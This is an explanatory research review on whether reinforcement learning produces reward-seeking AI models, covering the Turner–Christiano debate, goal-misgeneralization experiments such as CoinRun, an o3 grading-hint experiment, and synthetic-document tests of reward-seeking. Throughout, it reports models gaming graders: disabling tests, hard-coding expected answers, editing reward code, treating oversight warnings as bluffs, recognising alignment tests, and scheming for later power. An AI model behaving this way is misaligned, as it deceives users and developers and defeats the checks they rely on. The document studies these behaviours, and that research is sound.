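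Two other exceptions matter more for language models. The first is training on several kinds of task. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, only the mazes strengthen its maze skills, but both tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, because it could help with both. Turner adds that this training selects just as strongly for simply doing the tasks. The second exception is pretraining, which the 2022 essay did not analyse.

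Turner has since conceded that language models already understand reward when RL begins, so RL may be able to strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their training data that clever AIs pursue reward. But Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimiser unless developers set out to make one.

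### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who led the human-preference experiments with the hovering claw, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first approach over time.

This argument depends on reward sometimes differing from what the task asks for. Suppose one of the ten tests for a coding task contains a mistake. A policy that does what the task asks passes nine tests, while a policy that works out how to pass the tests can pass all ten. Christiano thought this difference would disappear only if the reward function were perfectly aligned with the task in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

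In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden found Turner's account plausible if reward and the task agree except in rare situations, such as the AI seizing control of its own reward. Finnveden found it less plausible if the two always differ slightly, as when an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward might not decide the outcome, because other features of the training algorithm could favour the policy that earns slightly less.

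Turner also argued that an agent can influence what it learns from. Suppose training has made an agent seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, so training never reinforces eating the blueberry. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that an agent that could predict how training would change it could also predict the higher reward, and would go for the blueberry.

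Cannell assumes in his objection that predicted reward steers the agent, which is the point in dispute. But even if Turner is right about the blueberry, an agent can avoid a reward only if it can predict it and has the option of staying away. A coding model doesn't have that option with small mistakes in the tests for its everyday tasks.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

A simple calculation shows how much a small difference in reward can matter. Suppose a network contains two complete policies and follows one of them in each episode. The task policy does what the task asks, and the grader policy does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Each update multiplies a policy's weight in the mixture by exp(ηR), where R is its average reward and η is the strength of the update. If the grader policy earns ΔR more than the task policy, then the odds in its favour after t updates are:

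odds(t) = odds(0) × exp(η·ΔR·t)

With η at 0.5 and a gap of 0.02, each update raises the odds by about 1 percent. After 1,000 updates, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. A grader policy that started at odds of one to ten thousand would then have odds of about two to one.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Reward gap ΔR | Growth in the odds after 1,000 updates | After 10,000 updates |
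|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.0005 | 1.3-fold | 12-fold |
| 0.005 | 12-fold | 72 billion-fold |
| 0.02 | 22,000-fold | About 3 × 10⁴³-fold |

With no gap, the odds never change and the network's initial tendencies decide the outcome, as in Turner's case of the red object. If the tests and the user's wishes differed on 50 of 10,000 coding tasks, the gap would be at most 0.005. A grader policy that detected the difference on only a tenth of those tasks would gain at most 0.0005.

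The gap can also be negative, because a model that guesses wrongly about its grader may do worse than one that simply does the task. The same formula then gives lower odds.

Carlsmith uses similar arithmetic against the argument that schemers (models that seek high reward in training as a way to gain power later) are likely because so many goals could motivate scheming. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ such goals for every goal of another kind, but each step of training can halve the number of candidates. Training can then overcome those odds if it favours the other kind by the equivalent of only 100 extra steps. In the two-policy calculation, a gap of 0.02 would overcome the same odds in about 6,900 updates.

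### Why rare thoughts gain slowly

The calculation so far is generous to Christiano, because the grader policy's odds grow at the same rate however rarely the network uses it. REINFORCE doesn't work like that, since it can only learn what the grader policy earns from episodes that follow it. Let p be the share of episodes that follow the grader policy, and give each policy a logit, as in the two-action example. With step size α, the average update changes the difference between the logits by:

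2α·p(1 − p)·ΔR

When p is tiny, so is the change. With η and α both at 0.5 and a gap of 0.02, the grader policy takes this long to reach half of all episodes:

| Grader policy's share at the start | Updates needed in the first calculation | Average updates needed with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,400 | 50 million |
| None | Never | Never |

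This supports Turner's point that a thought has to occur before reward can strengthen it, and it shows why pretraining matters. A network that starts from random weights has nothing resembling a grader policy, so it belongs near the bottom of the table. A language model that occasionally produces reasoning about hidden tests may start near the top, where a small advantage is enough for the grader policy to become dominant within a few thousand updates.

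In a real network, an update strengthens fragments of many habits at once, rather than one of two complete policies. What the model learns on one task may also change what it does on others. The numbers show how the reward gap and the starting share trade off, but they can't be used to predict how long a real training run would take.

### How often the grader and the task disagree

The size of the gap depends on the quality of the feedback. Following a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith expects advanced models trained on careless human feedback to fake good behaviour by default, because such feedback rewards it. For example, if raters prefer reports of success and rarely check them, a model that hides its failures will earn more reward than one that admits them.

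Cotra described models that try to score well in this way as playing the training game. Carlsmith objects that Cotra's definition doesn't clearly separate aiming at the reward process from aiming at the thing it rewards. The difference matters here, because only the first requires a policy to represent reward. Carlsmith illustrates it with a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins:

| Carlsmith's name | What the model wants | Must it represent the reward process? |
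|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins | No |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Something close to gold coins, such as gold things in general | No |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward for the current episode | Yes |
| Schemer | Power later on, with high reward now as a means to it | Yes |

An *episode* here means the period over which training pushes the model to do well, which may be longer than a single conversation. Carlsmith agrees with Turner that the structure of RL doesn't determine whether a model will seek reward, but thinks the possibility deserves special attention because seeking reward leads to high reward, especially in a model that understands its situation, and because developers can train away many of the other goals a model might have. For example, they can put a curious model in situations where following its curiosity reduces its reward, or offer gold cupcakes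 that earn no reward to a model that likes gold things.

But the cupcakes wouldn't distinguish a model that pursues coins from one that pursues reward, since both would ignore them. Only a mistake in the reward would distinguish the two, and it would favour the model that pursues reward. So adding more varied training tasks while keeping a flawed grader may remove one kind of wrong goal and encourage reward-seeking.

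It also matters how much training would have to change a model to make it seek reward. Carlsmith suggests that human feedback may leave a model motivated by something like human approval before it knows much about its training. Once it learns about raters and reward models, a small change might be enough to redirect that motivation towards them. But just as small a change might turn a liking for round gold things into a liking for gold coins, so this doesn't clearly favour either policies that represent reward or policies that don't.

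Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed, situationally aware model trained by the standard methods of 2023 would perform well in substantial part as a way to gain power. Carlsmith says this is a gut estimate. Any such model would have to represent how its training scores it, but the estimate leaves out models that want reward for its own sake.

### Simplicity and speed

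When two policies earn nearly the same reward, which one training produces depends on which is easier to find. People often argue that seeking reward is simpler because a single aim covers every task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists this simplicity as a reason to expect either reward-seeking or scheming.

Carlsmith's calculations suggest that the saving is small. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1 percent of them to store 10,000 concepts like honesty or reward. Each concept then takes about a million weights, a millionth of the total. Any capable model needs to understand both its task and how it is scored, so the only extra weights it needs are those that make one of these concepts its goal. Picking one concept out of 2⁵⁰ takes only 50 bits. Carlsmith offers these as toy calculations about schemers, but they apply equally to the choice between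 wanting gold coins and wanting reward. They apply less well to a policy made up of thousands of separate habits, because each habit needs its own weights.

Speed is an argument against policies that represent reward, since working out what a grader will reward takes computation. Carlsmith considers a network that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. A schemer that needs ten of those steps to decide to seek reward uses at least 0.1 percent of them. A model that wants reward for its own sake can skip that decision, but it still has to predict its grader, whereas a model with a suitable habit can just act. Mallen and Shlegeris think speed might favour collections of habits for this reason.

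A reward-seeker could also rely on habits most of the time and think about the grader only in unfamiliar situations. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers can easily include such thinking. A penalty on long answers would discourage it.

Redwood Research argues that training may remove reasoning that never affects behaviour during training. A schemer seeks reward only because it serves a long-term goal, but if seeking reward is always the best strategy during training, the part of the network that checks for exceptions has no effect. Training might remove that part and leave a model that seeks reward for its own sake. The same could happen to a policy's model of the grader if the grader's scores always match how well the task was done.

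### Different policies that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris describe training as selection among *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A pattern that aims to pass only the correct tests will do fairly well, but training will favour one that also passes the faulty tests and gets a high score from the reward model.

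Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward in this example. The AI might seek reward or something closely tied to it, which Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seeking, or it might be a schemer. It might also have what they call a kludge, a collection of narrower motivations, such as passing every test and flattering the reward model, that together earn as much as seeking reward would.

The kludge is a problem for Christiano's argument. A flawed grader favours policies that exploit its flaws, but a policy can do this out of habit, without predicting what the grader will reward. A model that always special-cases faulty tests may earn as much reward as one that reasons about why the tests are there.

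How well a kludge can do depends on how varied the training is. If developers use only five graders over a million episodes, training can refine a set of habits for each one over 200,000 episodes. With 100,000 graders, there are only ten episodes for each. A kludge has no habits suited to a new grader, while a model that can predict what will earn reward can do well immediately. Mallen and Shlegeris expect RL to strengthen the more general motivation in such cases, much as language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising every document.

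These considerations lead to different estimates for different policies:

| Policy | Did it have the concept of a grader before RL? | Does modelling the grader earn more? | How likely is it to model its grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network in the Boat Race | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Chatbot trained briefly with one reward model | Yes | Sometimes, where the ratings are flawed | Uncertain, because habits may be enough |
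| Reasoning model trained on thousands of coding tasks with imperfect tests | Yes | Yes | More likely than not, at least on similar tasks |

Training may not find the policy that would earn the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish RL without ever trying some exploits that would have raised their reward. A model might also be penalised for a crude exploit early in training and never try a subtler version that would have worked. Developers then test the trained model and may change its training if they find that it seeks reward, which makes reward-seeking less likely to persist unless the model learns to hide it.

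*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, warns that the original account omits the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motivations, which could matter more than any other factor. Selection by reward is therefore a better guide to a policy just after training than after the policy has spent months working and keeping notes.

Training might also produce a policy that represents reward without pursuing it. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, suggests that people and animals treat reward signals as evidence of what is valuable, much as they treat light reaching the eye as evidence of distance. On this view, someone who learned that a reward signal was fake would discount it, just as people discount an optical illusion once they know about it. Such an AI would use information about reward but have no interest in Turner's button.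 The proposal is about people and animals, and whether RL produces anything similar in a network is an open question.

### What later models did

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an early test of Turner's prediction. Denison and colleagues trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to change the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1 percent of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support, and it is good evidence that this model was not a reward optimizer.

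The 2024 result is weaker evidence about whether the model represented reward, because a policy can predict and satisfy its grader without touching the reward code. It also came two years before Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to learn how they were scored.

Models now commonly exploit flawed graders. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems with their work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a model that aims to score well.

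Christiano's and Turner's arguments both predict such exploits. Turner regards nearly all the known cases as specification gaming, not as attempts to get reward for its own sake. The follow-up on behavioral selection notes that the same exploit could come from seeking reward, wanting to appear successful, a collection of habits or scheming. In a new situation, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, while a model that had learned only habits suited to its training probably would not.

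MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. Mallen and Shlegeris say the resulting model cared about reward hacking in coding but behaved well in chat, and use it as an example of context-dependent motivation. This behaviour fits a kludge, but also a reward-seeker that expected graders in chat to reward good behaviour. To tell these apart, researchers would need to change what earns reward in one of the two settings and see whether the model adapts.

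A model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence, but it can be read in several ways. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. The difference between these last two matters for Turner's claim about what RL agents ultimately value, but both would require the model to represent its grader.

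On this narrower question, the evidence favours Christiano. Metagaming rose during o3's capabilities training, as we would expect if thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward. But the same rise would appear if the model had only become more willing to write such thoughts down.

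## Testing behaviour by separating reward from what usually accompanies it

Because written reasoning is ambiguous in this way, researchers also look at what policies do. In the basic test, they find something that always accompanied reward in training and build a situation where the two are separated. They then run the trained policy there to see which one it follows. They keep its weights fixed because further training would teach it which one to follow.

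### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives reward. In training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The game generates many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

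The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had earned high reward in training with a policy that hardly depended on the coin, the game's only source of reward.

The agent did miss the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found a 3.63 percent advantage for its own standard agent, but notes that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain this without any interest in the coin.

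An agent that runs to the end of the level could have learned to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so it had learned to go right.

Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, however, the network's value estimate was much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall. A policy that steered by this estimate would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. So a network can estimate future reward while its policy acts in a way that contradicts the estimate, although the policy might still use some of the information behind it.

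The CoinRun agent is good evidence that a trained network, and not just a handwritten table, can earn high reward without tracking what earns it. But moving the coin only separates the coin from its usual position, and the coin is also a correlate of reward. An agent that ran to the moved coin might have been responding to how coins look. To separate reward from coins, the researchers would have needed coins that no longer gave reward. This agent could not have noticed that change, because its network had no reward input and the episode ended as soon as the coin gave reward. Failing the test is therefore evidence that a policy does not track reward, but passing it would have been very weak evidence that the policy does.

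Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. If a policy that ignores the coin misses half of the moved coins, it loses 1 percent of the available reward. In the simple calculation with two competing policies, with η at 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the better policy by about 150 over 1,000 updates. Training would then favour a policy that follows coins, though that policy still need not represent reward.

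### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues ran the same kind of test in other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | The way to the right |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The way to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow diagonal line gives reward | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | The yellow gem, 89 percent of the time |
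| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Keys, including ones it couldn't use |

The second maze has no right answer, because training rewarded yellow lines and neither the gem nor the red line is one. The result shows that colour mattered more than shape to this agent, but neither choice would have been a failure to represent reward.

In Keys and Chests, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. While chests are plentiful, nearly every key leads to a reward. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The delay reduced its discounted reward. With γ at 0.99, a chest opened fifty steps later counts for about 40 percent less.

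The game also shows the keys the agent is carrying, in a corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these, although it already had them. We would expect this from a policy that moves towards anything that looks like a key, but not from one that represents how keys lead to reward.

Unlike the corner in the maze, these keys were useful in training. The agent may have a state that wrongly predicts reward from keys, or it may approach keys without predicting reward. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which, as with the boat that keeps circling when the targets stop giving reward.

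### A hint about which number earns reward

Researchers can include reward itself in a test of a language model by describing it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* does this with three versions of OpenAI's o3: one from early in its capabilities training, one from late in that training, and the production model, which had also been through safety training. A metadata field hints that an odd number earns reward, while the prompt asks for a different kind of number. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint and gives an odd number.

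The researchers wanted a simple task because they had found richer ones hard to interpret. In those richer tasks, the model often recognised an alignment test correctly, kept reasoning at length, and then chose the misaligned action anyway. This counted against their initial view that the model was trying to work out whether a scenario was real. A request for a number contains no scenario that the model could judge to be real or fake.

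The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or production o3, even when the researchers reworded the instructions. The wording changed the rates a lot, so the difference between the versions is more informative than any single rate.

A model might follow any conspicuous hint, whatever it was about, so the researchers tested this by renaming the field. The model didn't follow the hint when the field was called a cost, a loss or an evaluation. When it was called "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint more and more as training went on. If the model had been copying whatever the metadata suggested, it would have given the same answer under every name. It was using what the name meant, and its response extended to other words for being marked well.

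The researchers also made the hint harder to read by writing it in a programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in. By the end of capabilities training, the model decoded the hint entirely in its written reasoning and then followed it. This much reasoning suggests that the model wasn't following the hint by reflex, though a model trained on hard problems may decode any puzzle it finds.

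The model might also have mistaken the hint for a sign of what the user wanted. So the researchers added to the prompt that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, more and more emphatically, that they did not want it. The late version of the model still followed the hint some of the time. It also did so when told in the prompt that its answer was almost certain to be checked, and when told that a person would read its reasoning if it broke the instructions. In some cases with this second warning, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

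At least in those cases, the late version distinguished what the user had asked for from what it predicted would earn reward, and acted on the latter. This is strong evidence that it modelled the grader (the third grade of representation), even though no reward depended on its answer.

The model's goal is less clear. Discussing the experiment, one commenter argued that only a model that seeks reward on the current episode would behave like this, because a model seeking reward for long-term influence would be foolish to reveal an obvious fault that developers can easily train away. A researcher on the experiment replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the behaviour. The researcher added that capabilities training had given the model little reason to look well behaved, and that it could correctly judge that such a small offence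 would not lead to heavy retraining. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

The experiment also depends on the model believing its prompt. The researchers warn that they could not just write that odd numbers lead to shutdown and assume the model would act as if this were true. The model repeatedly considers almost every plausible reading of the prompt. Other experiments try to avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through finetuning.

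### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In August 2026, a critic of research on reward-seeking distinguished two things that RL might produce in a model. A *reward-instilled reflex* is a behaviour that earned reward in training and persists in contexts where it no longer serves a purpose. A model with *flexible reward-pursuit* changes its behaviour if its usual way of getting reward stops working or if it learns that something else earns reward.

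Psychologists similarly distinguish stimulus–response habits from goal-directed behaviour, which is the subject of *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024). The classic test is to make a reward worthless, for example by feeding a rat until it is full, and see whether the rat keeps pressing the lever that delivers food.

The critic's main example of a reflex is the writing style of recent models, which many users find mannered and repetitive. A common explanation is that other models graded the writing during RL and a few stock phrasings reliably scored well. A steering experiment by Anthropic partly supports this. The phrasings presumably earned reward because someone expected users to like them. But when a user tells Claude Fable 5 that they dislike these phrasings, the model can agree, explain accurately why the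 phrasings don't work on this user, and then use them again in the same conversation. A model that was flexibly trying to please the user would have changed its style.

This shows that the habit doesn't depend on pleasing the user, but it may still depend on the judge. If the judge only checked whether certain features were present, a model that pursued the judge's approval would also keep using them, however much the user complained. The critic makes the related point that such a judge's scores wouldn't depend on whether the features still had their intended effect. As with the flattering chatbot, a better test would be whether the model kept using these phrasings after learning that its judge marks them down.

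o3's behaviour in the hint experiment looks more like flexible pursuit than a fixed habit, since its answer changed with the name of the field. Some AI agents attack a system to improve a test score and, when one approach fails, use what they learned to try another. This also looks more like flexible pursuit, because a fixed habit couldn't adapt to failure in this way.

The critic accepts that models sometimes pursue reward flexibly and asks why they don't do it all the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one of its main tests because the model cheated so much. The critic used the same model almost every day to discuss and write software, and never saw it cheat in a comparable way. The critic argues that models pursue reward when it looks as though they will be graded, and behave differently otherwise.

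*RL creates split personas* similarly proposes that, with enough RL, a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. A persona here includes values and beliefs, such as the belief that the situation is simulated. The essay calls this account far from proven.

The critic also described an informal version of the separation test, based on personal observations. When Claude models worked towards a score they could see, they fixated on it and exploited its flaws. When they instead read the scoring criteria as a description of what the critic wanted, with no score, they used better judgement and came closer to the real aim. The task and criteria stayed the same, but besides losing the score, the working model could now read the criteria, which only the judge had seen before, and was told to use its own judgement instead of applying them literally. A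 controlled study would have to change one of these things at a time.

### Objections to the distinction

One of the metagaming researchers objected that the critic relied too much on personal experience, since other users regularly see models exploit tests in ordinary coding work. The researcher also pointed to growing evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The critic replied that the first claim sounded plausible and the second was already convincing, but that the critic was arguing in the essay only that these behaviours depend on context. The researcher thought this claim was much weaker than the general impression the essay gave.

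Another objection is that the critic's observations don't separate grading from task length and supervision. Settings that look graded also tend to be long runs with nobody checking in, while ordinary use tends to involve short exchanges and frequent corrections. One commenter described leaving a coding agent to work until a few hundred tests passed, and returning to find that it had disabled fifteen tests and written the answers to ten others into the code. Perhaps the lack of supervision mattered more than the tests. To find out, researchers would have to try short tasks with a visible score and long tasks without one.

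Others questioned the distinction between a reflex and the pursuit of reward. As training becomes more varied, a reflex may come to depend on more features of the situation, until it is hard to tell from pursuit. A model that pursues reward also need not cheat at every opportunity if it expects a penalty for getting caught. It might work honestly while that goes well and cheat only when stuck. If so, a user who gives it manageable tasks could see nothing suspicious for months.

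The distinction between reflex and pursuit is still useful even though the boundary is blurred. Researchers can treat the two as ends of a scale and place a behaviour on it by measuring how much the behaviour changes when they change what earns reward. A model may be at different points on that scale for different behaviours. For example, Claude Fable 5 could have a fixed habit in its prose and still reason flexibly about the tests for its code.

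### How the test can mislead

**Incompetence can look like a different aim.** An agent that misses a moved coin may have gone somewhere else on purpose, or it may just be lost. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell these apart by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path if the agent was heading for some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent was following a policy with no goal, averaged over such policies. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the agent had a goal is:

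p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

They checked this in a small gridworld. When they moved the goal and the policy walked to the goal's old position, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy had a goal. When they moved the starting point and a policy that had memorised one route got stuck, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, and a high probability shows only that the path looks goal-directed, not that the network represents a goal. For most games, the practical check is whether the agent still avoids hazards and consistently reaches a particular place, as the CoinRun agent did.

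**Researchers may separate reward from the wrong correlate.** If they had only moved the coin, they could not have told whether the agent was going right or going to the wall. The style example has the same problem, because telling a model that the user dislikes a phrase does not change the judge's preference. Researchers can find such a mistake by making a second change that should not affect the behaviour if their favoured explanation is correct, and checking whether it does.

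A test may also barely separate two aims because they lead to similar behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that wants only chests with one that wants keys as well. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, wanting keys still leads an agent to open chests, so the two agents do much the same thing. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that wants keys usually makes long detours. Researchers can catch this overlap before testing a policy by comparing the best possible play under each aim.

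**The model may recognise the test.** This was hardly a concern with the CoinRun agent, but a language model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested for misbehaviour. One of the researchers who built the hint experiment would bet that production o3's restraint depends heavily on such thoughts, because when it declines the hint, it writes at length that it may be in an alignment test. Nobody had yet tested whether those thoughts caused the restraint in this experiment. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience.

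The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is that it writes about being tested and also behaves differently when researchers make the scenario more or less realistic. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. The underlying difficulty, as *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out, is that researchers have to monitor a model to see how it would act if nobody were monitoring it, so they have to make it falsely believe that nobody is.

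**The result may hold only in the setting tested.** In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level then found coins anywhere in it. In the first maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Varying the target's location during training worked with a small region in one game but required a larger one in the other, and testing only one game would not have revealed this difference.

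The same problem is more serious with language models. In 2026 Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model did what it believed would earn high reward on the current task, even when this was harmful or clearly against the wishes of the user or developer. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested reward or grading, so testing it only on ordinary conversations would have missed the reward-seeking.

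## Testing behaviour by changing what the model believes is rewarded

The odd-number hint showed that a model can act on what its prompt suggests a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know how strongly a model does this and whether more RL strengthens the tendency, but prompts turned out not to be good enough for answering those questions.

### Why a statement in the prompt is a poor test

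In the prompt version of the test, a short coding question came with a note that, for example, the grader rewards double quotes around text and users prefer single quotes. A second prompt swapped the two preferences. If a model used double quotes more often with the first prompt than with the second, it was following what the grader rewards over what users prefer.

When researchers instructed models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership above all else, the test correctly identified which one each model had been told to please. Two o3 checkpoints (versions saved early and late in capabilities training, before any safety training) sided with the grader wherever the note appeared in the prompt, but the test couldn't establish which of them did so more. With the note in the user's message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 56 percentage points and the late one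 by 69. The gaps between the grader and OpenAI's leadership were 50 and 48 points. With the note in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training, was even less consistent. With the note in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 points in one pairing and 40 in the other. When the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", it leaned slightly against the grader in both pairings.

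The models' reasoning suggests why. In one case, GPT-5.5's reasoning raised the possibility that a stated preference was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". In another transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and the test would have recorded this as loyalty to users. Such a prompt involves two graders, the one in the note and the one the model suspects is marking the test. The researchers control only what the model reads about the first.

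Clear cases like these were rare in the o3 checkpoints. More often, their reasoning about the test was too long to tell which step had determined the answer. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have shrunk its gaps regardless of its attitude toward graders.

A model may also go along with a statement without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a labelled part of a small model's prompt. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it treated the fact as its own knowledge in only 9 percent of answers. A model that only goes along with what its prompt says about a grader may not behave as it would if it believed it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring Reward-Seeking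 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that prompts can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

### Invented documents and opposed beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before the test began, so that the test could be an ordinary coding task with no mention of a grader's preferences. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues a model's training on invented documents so that it comes to believe the claims in them.

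The documents concern Python coding choices that have no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a one-line list comprehension or add the items one at a time in a for-loop. Text can go in single or double quotes, and a program can either catch its errors or stop when one occurs. The researchers described imaginary worlds in which one of four authorities prefers one option. The authorities were OpenAI's code grader, the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law. The law serves as a control, because a model has little reason to think about it while coding.

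A language model wrote about 4,600 documents from each description. One is a script for a video in which an engineer reviews a colleague's code and explains that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. Another is a training manual on the for-loops that European law supposedly requires in aviation software. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never show AI models responding to those preferences, because a model that read about such responses might imitate them.

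A single comparison takes four steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, with equal amounts of text about each.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let f be a habit and ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the opposing authority. R is the share of answers that show f. The gap between the copies is:

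Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of p. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers use log-odds because a plain difference in rates runs out of room near 0 and 100 percent. Going from 50 to 54 percent is a change of 0.16 in log-odds, while going from 95 to 99 percent is a change of 1.65.

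### Belief transfer

The researchers also tried a simpler version of the test, using documents about only one authority at a time. It failed on models they had trained to please a known authority, because the models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The models' reasoning showed the cause. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read that European law requires comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. A model whose only goal is to please users could sensibly guess that users like whatever the grader rewards, so belief transfer need not be a mistake.

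Some simple algebra shows how opposing the two authorities deals with this. Suppose the log-odds that a model writes a comprehension rise or fall by g according to what it thinks the grader prefers, and by u according to what it thinks users prefer. If it reads only about the grader and assumes that users agree, the two copies differ by 2(g + u). If it reads that users want the opposite, they differ by 2(g − u). Some invented values for g and u give these gaps:

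| Model | Documents about the grader only | Grader set against users |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases only the grader (g = 2, u = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Pleases only users (g = 0, u = 2) | 4 | −4 |
| Pleases both equally (g = 2, u = 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Ignores both (g = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 |

With documents about the grader alone, a model that pleases only users looks exactly like one that pleases only the grader. Setting the grader's preferences against users' preferences distinguishes the two models. But a model that cares equally about pleasing both then has a gap of zero, even though its beliefs about the grader affect what it writes, so a zero gap wouldn't show that a policy ignores its grader. A clearly positive gap is better evidence that a policy takes its grader into account, provided that the documents about the grader aren't more persuasive than those about users.

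### Checking the method on models with a known loyalty

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They first told the model whom to please and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority read as its own aim, and trained it on the result. When asked directly whom they optimise for, the finished models named the intended authority in 99 percent of answers for the grader, 82 percent for users and 94 percent for OpenAI's leadership.

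On short Python tasks, all three models leaned towards what their intended authority wanted. For example, the model trained to please the grader was 81 percentage points more likely to use comprehensions when the grader wanted them and users didn't than in the reverse case.

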